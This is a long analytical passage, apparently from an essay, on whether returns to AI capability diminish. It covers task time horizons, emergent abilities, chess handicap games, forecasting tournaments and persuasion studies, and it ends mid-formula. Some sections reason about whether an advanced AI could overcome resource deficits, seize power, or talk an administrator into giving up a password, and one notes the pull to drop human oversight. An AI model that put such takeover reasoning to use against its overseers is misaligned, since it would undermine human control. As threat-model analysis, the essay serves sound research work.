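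The compounding formula also assumes that failures are random, but many depend on the task. METR examined how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. The tasks GPT-5 always failed evidently included something it could not do. A developer can therefore lengthen the horizon by teaching a model new kinds of step as well as by reducing its random errors, which may partly explain why horizons have grown faster than the falling loss would suggest.

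Agents can also correct their mistakes, whereas in the formula every mistake is fatal. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong but corrects 90 percent of its errors in time. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the agent's limit rises from 69 steps to 693. If it corrects 95 percent, the limit doubles again. A small improvement in checking can therefore extend the tasks an agent can complete as much as a small improvement in accuracy, provided that the agent can recognise an error and has time to undo it. Running a program's tests makes errors easy to recognise, while a payment sent to the wrong account may be impossible to undo.

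### Where the horizons stand

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

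Performance on long tasks is hard to measure. When a model passes nearly every task in the collection, the point where its success rate falls to one half lies beyond the longest tasks, so there is little data to estimate it from. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because someone has to pay an expert for days of work on each attempt, and some experts fail. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest. Long projects also tend to have goals that no program can score.

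METR published a new collection on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the difficulty of measurement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

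Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. That is about as fast as effective compute is growing, so recent returns have hardly diminished on this measure. Pretraining alone should have produced growth of about 43 percent. The rest presumably comes from RL, longer reasoning and better error correction, and that growth may not continue if those methods run into limits.

Two reanalyses suggest how reliable METR's time horizon trend is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of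 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth easier to achieve, but the past year's growth came on longer tasks, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

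More seriously, the trend may not hold outside tasks that a computer can score. For its update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam puts the horizon for real work at OpenAI at about 12 minutes, less than a hundredth of the extrapolated figure, and the horizon at Google even lower.

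That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. It compares an extrapolation for the best model with the performance of the models those companies were actually using. When Naam matches the models, the ratio for OpenAI falls from 133 to 33. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80 percent at any task length. Even so, a 33-fold gap is large, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The compounding of small gains is best established for work that a computer can check, and much less certain for work that depends on judgment.

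### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers were arguing about abrupt gains in ability before anyone measured time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The paper collects tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero at arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such abilities, which worried people who hoped to foresee dangerous ones.

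Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of the jumps. They examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that more than 92 percent of the claimed cases came from two ways of scoring. One of these gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols it got wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

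By the compounding formula, small gains in accuracy can produce large jumps in success on tasks that require many correct steps. If an answer has 100 tokens and every one must be right, a model that gets 92 percent of tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in 4,000 attempts. Halving its errors, to 96 percent accuracy, raises the success rate to only 1.7 percent. Three more halvings bring token accuracy to 98, 99 and 99.5 percent, and the success rate to 13, 37 and 61 percent. The error rate falls by the same proportion each time, but the success rate stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

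Fogelson and colleagues extend this account to benchmarks in general. If L is the reducible loss and an answer has T tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly e^(−LT), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, this gives an S-shaped curve that stays flat, climbs and flattens again. On the same horizontal axis, the number of "nines" of reliability (99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three) rises in a straight line. The flat top of the S-shaped curve can mislead people as much as the sudden climb, because a model that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent barely moves on the chart but makes only a tenth as many errors.

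Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, models of identical design either learned the skill or largely failed to, with few results in between. As models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose smoothly, although an individual run could still jump. A developer who trains a single very large model sees only one of these possible outcomes.

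The dispute is partly about which scale to use. Equal steps on the ECI need not be equal gains in ability, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the same is true of every measure of AI. A small gain on a benchmark may be a large gain in what a model can do, or the reverse, so the shape of the curve, whether smooth or jagged, can't show by itself whether returns are diminishing. Judging that also requires asking what a given improvement is worth to someone.

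### When the world also scores all or nothing

Schaeffer's team showed that giving partial credit can make progress easier to predict, but some tasks don't allow it. A mathematical proof with one false step that nobody can repair proves nothing. So for a mathematician, the sudden change from failed proofs to valid ones is a real jump, even if the model's accuracy at each step improved smoothly.

In autumn 2026 AI proved several theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI proved the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do much better. Anthropic followed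 on December 2 with a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem, a question about whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces always leave some smaller part of the space unchanged. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Claude model found a counterexample, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

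Such results are hard to predict from loss curves. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models have improved only modestly at predicting text, but they have gone from solving no open problems in mathematics to solving some of the best-known ones. Lower loss explains only part of that change, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also contributed.

Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them. A model that produces a correct proof once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who must trust a single attempt. With a reliable checker to discard the failures, a developer can run 4,600 independent attempts and have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one correct proof. The success rate needed for a useful ability is therefore much lower than a 50 percent horizon suggests. Repeated attempts do not help when a task allows only one try or when nobody can recognise the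 right answer.

Mathematics as a whole is less all-or-nothing than a single proof. Long before OpenAI's result, mathematicians had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from 3 to about 2.37, and every improvement counted as progress. OpenAI published the faster method in October and the proof that no method can beat it in November. Its October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, solved half of a famous prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. Dan Kagan-Kans describes the October proof in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

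Open problems also differ in difficulty. If their difficulty is spread evenly, a steadily improving model will solve them at a steady rate, even though each one goes from unsolved to solved all at once. Progress across the field jumps only if many problems are about equally difficult and a model passes that level quickly. The cluster of results in autumn 2026 suggests that something like this happened, but developers also began using far more computing power on such problems, which would also bring the solutions closer together in time.

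Partial success may also be worth little in other activities. A break-in that gets past four of a network's five defences usually achieves nothing, and a drug that is almost safe stays off the market. In such cases, an AI system's accuracy can improve smoothly while the system remains harmless or useless until shortly before it becomes dangerous or useful.

### The last human steps

Most work involves several people or machines, and one poor contribution can spoil the rest. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of each task, multiplied together. Raising the quality of each of ten tasks from 90 to 99 percent therefore raises the product's value from 35 to 90 percent of the ideal.

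Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are already good. Raising one of ten tasks from 50 to 100 percent always doubles the product's value. If the other nine are perfect, the value rises from half the ideal to the full ideal, but if they are at 50 percent, it rises only from about a thousandth of the ideal to two thousandths. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together. It also means that the least reliable part of a process limits how much an excellent AI system can add to the rest.

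Time works in a similar way. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. The person still has to spend 10 hours on the rest, so output can rise at most tenfold. If AI does 99 hours, it can rise a hundredfold. In general, if AI instantly does a share s of the work, output rises by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Automating the first nine of the 100 hours raises output by about 10 percent, while automating nine of the last ten multiplies it by ten. Returns increase rather than diminish, because each further hour that AI takes over raises output by more than the one before.

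Employers will not always reach that ceiling. If the person has to check the AI's work, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing it would have, the job takes 19 hours instead of 10 and output rises only about fivefold. Customers may not want ten times as much, and some jobs have to wait for a laboratory experiment or a court ruling. The last steps are also likely to be the hardest for AI. In AI research, they may well include the kinds of judgments that the models METR tested made badly, such as deciding what is worth measuring. Automating each remaining step brings a larger gain but may also take more effort, and the formula doesn't show which rises faster.

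Economists have drawn different conclusions from weak links. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), expect economic growth to accelerate slowly, if at all, because weak links keep output dependent on the tasks that people still do. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), consider workers who can spend the time that automation saves them on their remaining tasks. They do those tasks better, so automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay. The remaining tasks also become harder to automate, because a machine has to compete with someone who gives them full attention. A firm may therefore automate nothing for years and then automate a whole group of tasks at once, even though the machines improved gradually.

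Employers can also remove a human step without waiting for AI to do it well. If AI does 99 hours of a 100-hour task and a person spends the last hour approving the result, that approval is the only thing limiting the increase in output to a hundredfold. When people did all the work, dropping the approval would have raised output by only about 1 percent. Employers are therefore more tempted to drop human oversight as AI takes over the rest of the work, whether or not the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked.

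## How much does extra ability buy in games, forecasting and persuasion?

The value of extra ability depends on how much chance affects the result and how often someone can use the same small advantage again. Nobody has measured how much extra intelligence would help in running a government or seizing one, so both sides of the argument reason from activities where performance is measured. Board games offer the cleanest measurements. Forecasting and persuasion are closer to politics, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have little advantage over trained people in either.

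### Ratings and computing power

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If players A and B have ratings a and b, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91 percent. An 800-point lead means 100 to 1, or 99 percent. Fogelson and colleagues describe an equivalent lottery, in which each player holds a number of tickets and a single draw decides the game. Every 400 points of rating multiply a player's tickets by ten.

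Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how ratings rise with computing power in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of tokens. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method by which a program learns a game purely by playing against itself. He then had copies saved at various stages of training play one another about 700 million times. Each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly 500 Elo points, regardless of board size.

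*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) applied the same method to two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found a gentler slope of about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) instead used historical ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, while their computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

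The Elo formula converts these slopes into the score a player could expect against an opponent with less compute.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Score with 2 times the compute | Score with 10 times | Score with 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 59% | 78% | 93% |
| Chess (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
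| Go (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 60% | 80% | 94% |

The rows for chess and Go are rougher than the others because later programs had better methods as well as faster computers. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but programmers were also improving their methods over those six decades, and a correlation can't fully separate the causes.

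Returns diminish in all five games when measured in Elo points, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. When measured in lottery tickets, they still diminish in Connect Four, where ten times the compute brings about 3.5 times as many tickets. But in Hex it brings about 18 times as many, so a player's odds against a fixed opponent rise faster than compute. Neumann and Gros could not explain why tickets increase so much faster in Hex. They suggest that the cause may be a difference between the games or Jones's networks, which grew deeper as well as wider.

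Jones had summed up his own result more modestly, as a rule that a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the time. (His slope of 500 points implies 70 percent; exactly two-thirds would need a slope of 400.) He noticed that a simple game follows the same rule. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, the player with more compute wins two times in three. Jones wonders whether compute in Hex also gives a player a bigger pool of strategies, but he says the match may be a coincidence.

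### Where a lead in rating matters most

A given gain in rating improves a player's results most against a close rival and hardly at all against a far weaker one. If a player starts 400 points behind a rival and improves 100 points at a time, the player's expected score rises from 9 percent to 15, 24, 36 and 50, and then to 64, 76, 85 and 91. The steps just before and after equality each add 14 percentage points, more than twice as much as the first and last steps.

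This is why further progress in chess can seem valuable or useless, depending on the opponent. In 2021 the engine Stockfish had a rating 665 points above the highest any human has reached, which would give it about 98 percent of the points against that player at his peak. Later improvements could add only about two percentage points. As Fogelson and colleagues remark, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so the extra strength of the best engines is of no use to someone who only wants to beat humans, though it may decide games against other engines.

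Ratings stop rising at perfect play. The Connect Four agents improved steadily until they came within about ten points of a program that solves the game exactly, then levelled off. Jones's best Hex models also played level with a perfect opponent. How soon a player reaches that ceiling depends on how hard the game is. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and widened the rating gap between random and perfect play by 500 points. Nobody has solved chess or Go, so nobody knows how much further play can improve. The real world is larger than either game, but we can't infer from its size how much of it anyone can control.

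A player can also lose a contest because of weaknesses that barely affect its average performance. Neumann and Gros measured how closely their networks' evaluations of positions matched a perfect solver's, and found that the resulting loss was a poor predictor of how well the networks played. The loss is an average, so it gives positions that a good opponent would steer towards the same weight as positions that would never arise. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect cheap AI models to catch up with expensive ones in most respects, but not in adversarial settings, where the stronger side wins by finding situations its opponent does not know. They compare this to running races, in which a tiny difference in speed decides who gets the medal.

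### Playing without a rook

Once an engine wins 98 percent of its games from an equal start, its win rate can't show how much further it has improved. One way to measure further improvement is to have the engine start with fewer pieces. These handicap games are also closer to what worries people about advanced AI, which is that a smarter player might win even if it starts with far fewer resources.

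The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has versions trained for odds games, in which it starts with less material than its opponent. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event in which 19 strong players met the engine, mostly with one of its rooks missing. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to play seriously. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer, playing up to a dozen games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player, and several held master titles.

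An extra rook is normally a decisive advantage between good players, and a perfect player would not lose with one. Leela won because people make mistakes and it kept the board complicated until they did. The humans had little room for error. As measured by the engine Stockfish, none of them won a game with less than 97 percent accuracy, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage through the humans' small errors, waited for a serious one that made the game close, and then won with the help of a few more small ones. Errors compound over a long task like a chess game, and in these games Leela's moves helped determine which positions the humans had to handle.

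Leela's advantage over people depends heavily on how long they have to think. In three-minute games with two seconds added per move, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. The Leela Chess Zero project calculates that the engine's results without a rook correspond to a rating of about 2900 at that speed, but only about 2320 in slow games, where people have an hour and a half.

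An even larger handicap shows roughly how much skill can make up for. In early 2026 Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 fast games in which it gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86 percent in the first 300 or so games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games on those terms, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman is sure that Leela would do worse with every minute added to the clock.

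Superhuman skill can make up for a large deficit, but not for every deficit, and it makes up for less when the weaker player has time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine would break even against a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight. The world's leading players are rated well above both levels, so they should still beat it with either handicap.

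These results are evidence against the views that the side with more resources must win and that a clever enough mind can win from any position. They are harder to apply to conflicts outside chess. In chess both sides see the whole board and know the rules, and an engine can practise on the real game, which Hanania rightly says no machine can do with world politics. In other conflicts, a weaker side can also even the odds by stealing or buying resources, or by persuading the opponent's allies to change sides. And the people in Jerusalem played without an engine. With advice from Stockfish, even the weakest of them could have kept the advantage of an extra rook, much as people facing a hostile AI might hold their own with the help of a trustworthy one.

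### The part of a forecast that chance decides

Perfect play in a game like Connect Four guarantees at least the best result that a player can force from the position. Even a perfect forecaster has no guarantee of being right, because some events cannot be predicted from any evidence available beforehand.

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose the available evidence supports a probability p, and a forecaster says f. The expected score is

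p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on skill. The first is irreducible, like the part of a language model's loss that no training can remove. If p is 70 percent, the first term is 0.21, which is also the score a perfect forecaster can expect. A forecaster who says 60 percent can expect 0.22, and one who says 65 percent can expect 0.2125. Halving the error from ten percentage points to five therefore improves the score by 0.0075, and halving it again improves it by less than 0.002.

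Forecasting gets harder further into the future. Barak and Edelman argue that superior intellect stops helping with long-term strategy beyond some horizon, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. If an error doubles every three days, a forecaster who halves the initial error can see three days further ahead, and has to halve it again for the next three. The precision required therefore grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. Weather forecasting gives some idea of the computing power this takes. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase improves a three-day forecast by about a third of a degree.

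However, the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect depends on the evidence they have. A forecaster who has read ten thousand local newspapers faces a different p from one who has read two, and AI can read far more than any person. A strategist also doesn't always need to see far ahead. Leela did not foresee at move one how it would win without a rook. At every move, it looked a short way ahead, better than its opponent could. Barak and Edelman reply to this kind of point that people will have AI tools for short-term work too, so a machine with long-term plans of its own would be competing against humans with machines and would gain little from its strength in short-term work. That defence depends on who has which tools, and the chess players who faced Leela did not have Stockfish.

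### AI systems against expert forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They reason that the best human forecasters may already be close to the irreducible error.

When they published it, AI was still clearly behind, but it has since caught up, or very nearly. The closest thing to a direct contest is a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where a team of AI forecasting systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the AI team's scores against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

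| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead last summer was so small that two equally good teams would show a gap of that size or larger about 94 percent of the time. Humans still took the top four places in the individual rankings, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Adding weaker systems to the AI team made it much worse, and all 274 systems together scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes another Metaculus competition, the Summer Cup, in which AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place on August 20. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such systems, had written a year earlier that AI systems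 could not compete with the best humans.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests many more systems but compares them with people less directly. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions, which more often concern one-off events, from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

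In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, where they had kept their largest lead. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters still had a Brier score of about 0.039 on those questions, compared with about 0.059 for the best AI.

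*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, objects that every claim of parity compares improving AI systems with human forecasts made at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but this main objection is sound. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for how hard the questions are, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked under severe time pressure and without the teams in which they do best. The Metaculus tournaments don't compare current AI systems with old human forecasts, and they point to the same result.

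Another objection is that a system can do well on market questions by copying the market. ForecastBench's team found that when GPT-4.5 was given the market's price along with a question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compared each entrant with the market price. As of August 11, 442 of the entrants with enough resolved questions had done worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

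Matching the market price is respectable because the price already combines what many informed people know. But a forecaster with a worse overall score can still be useful by knowing something the market does not. Vaticinus Research tested for this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added close to nothing to the price throughout two years of rapid growth in scale. In the one round with public human forecasts, superforecasters passed the same test by an order of magnitude. The preprint dates from June, so it doesn't cover the systems behind the July announcement, and one round is weak evidence about the humans. Still, it suggests that forecasters with equal scores may differ in original judgment.

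AI has drawn level with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though by a much smaller margin than before. The gap has been near zero for two seasons, which could mean either that both sides have reached the limit set by chance or that AI is still improving and happens to be passing the human level now. Another year of tournaments should show which. Four professionals finished above every machine, which is a reason to doubt that the machines have already reached the limit.

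### When a small edge repeats

Even if forecasters are near the limit on each question, a small advantage can be worth a great deal to someone who uses it thousands of times. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting the founder of a forecasting startup who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and Alexander believes him.

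A forecaster with a small edge could turn $35 into $2 million by betting often enough. Suppose a trader wins 55 percent of bets that pay even money, a success rate hardly distinguishable from a coin flip on any single question. The trader's money grows fastest in the long run if each stake is a tenth of the total. A win then multiplies the total by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9, so the total typically grows by about half a percent per bet. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, which takes roughly 2,200 such bets, or ten a day for seven months.

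Such growth can't last. Someone has to take the other side of each bet, and a trader with millions to place soon moves the price against himself. The advantage also shrinks when rivals bring similar systems. Founders who lost their $35 are less likely to talk about it at a conference, so the story is weak evidence of how well a typical system would do. It can be consistent with Dominus's finding that no entrant reliably beat the market price, because a trader can skip the thousands of questions on which the market is right, while ForecastBench entrants have to answer whatever comes up. Some profits may also come from reacting to news faster than other people, which doesn't require better judgment.

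Repetition helps in the same way whenever there are many attempts and no single failure ends the effort. A player who wins 60 percent of games wins a match of 25 games about 85 percent of the time and a match of 101 games about 98 percent of the time. A strategist who gets only one chance can't benefit from repetition, so Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger for a single gamble on a distant outcome than for a long series of small, correctable decisions. Seizing power may be closer to the single gamble.

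### Changing people's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuasion, but it is narrower than people often assume. They expect AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Most experiments have tested an easier task, shifting opinions on political questions in which the participants have little at stake.

The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025). They had 24 language models of widely different sizes write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, and measured the opinions of 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently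 and staying on topic, and size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for that. Leading models already did both nearly every time, so they had little room to improve on either.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations, which let people ask questions and object, unlike a single message. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Talking with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message of about 200 words from the same model, depending on the model.

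Greater scale again made models more persuasive, but only slightly. Each tenfold increase in effective compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, gaining ten more points through scale alone would take about two million times as much effective compute. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

Other changes had much larger effects. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, and the number of checkable claims a model made accounted for much of the difference between more and less persuasive conversations. Combining everything that worked moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had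 started opposed. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and about 30 percent of the claims were wrong when the methods were combined.

Both studies found that the returns to model scale level off, but they differ on whether persuasion is near a ceiling. Training and instructions still made models more persuasive, which suggests that people were not close to the limit of how far argument can move them. This is not especially reassuring about manipulation, because both are cheap. With the extra training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

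Neither study compares AI with skilled human persuaders or asks people to act against their interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues, goes some way towards both. Participants took a quiz with a bonus for correct answers, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive than they were, whether it argued for correct answers or for wrong ones, which cost the participants money. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, not the trained professionals the prediction refers to. The task was also very different from persuading a system administrator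 to hand over a password.

### One message and a whole campaign

A limit on what one conversation can achieve doesn't apply to a campaign in the same way, because a campaign can test many arguments and keep the best, return to the same people, and reach more people.

Talking to the same people repeatedly probably has diminishing returns too. In the Science study, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial effect remained after a month. If 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives each month, and a new conversation every month adds the same amount, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. On these assumptions, a campaign gains far more by talking to a second person than by talking to the first one again. Nobody has measured how repeated conversations add up, though, and people might tire of the arguments or come to trust the source.

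Reaching more people used to be expensive, because canvassers have to be hired and can hold only one conversation at a time. An AI system can hold as many conversations as its owner's computing power allows. The remaining constraint is voters' attention. Participants in these studies were paid to talk about politics with an AI system, and most voters will not do so unpaid unless they already talk to it about other things.

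People also hold firmer opinions about real elections than about most of the 707 issues. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), in which models argued for the candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a conversation with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points.

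Small effects can decide an election because 51 percent of the vote wins office just as 70 percent does. A candidate losing by 49 percent to 51 would narrowly win by persuading one in fifty of the opponent's voters to switch, but the same effort wouldn't change the outcome of a race that stands at 40 to 60. As with Elo ratings, an improvement matters most between close rivals, and the result depends on the difference between the two sides. If both parties use equally persuasive systems, much of the effect may cancel out. A party that has a better system only a few months before its opponent gains a lasting advantage if a close election falls within those months.

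## Will cheaper models catch up with the leaders?

A better AI system gives its owner an advantage only until rivals have one as good. Diminishing returns seem to help the rivals, since they can spend much less than the leader and end up only slightly behind. Gundlach and colleagues used a mathematical model they built in 2025 to predict that cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson from the earlier team, showed that the prediction holds on some measures of ability but not on others.

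### A fixed budget against a growing one

The 2025 model starts with two developers who each spend $1,000 on training, enough for about 10^20 operations. Each year, better chips multiply the computing power a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit equally from these improvements, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) while its spending stays at $1,000. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

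Hoffmann's scaling law converts compute into loss. The irreducible part is the same for both developers and cancels out, so after t years the follower's loss exceeds the leader's by

gap = A · [(g_h · g_a)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A · [(g_h · g_a · g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α)

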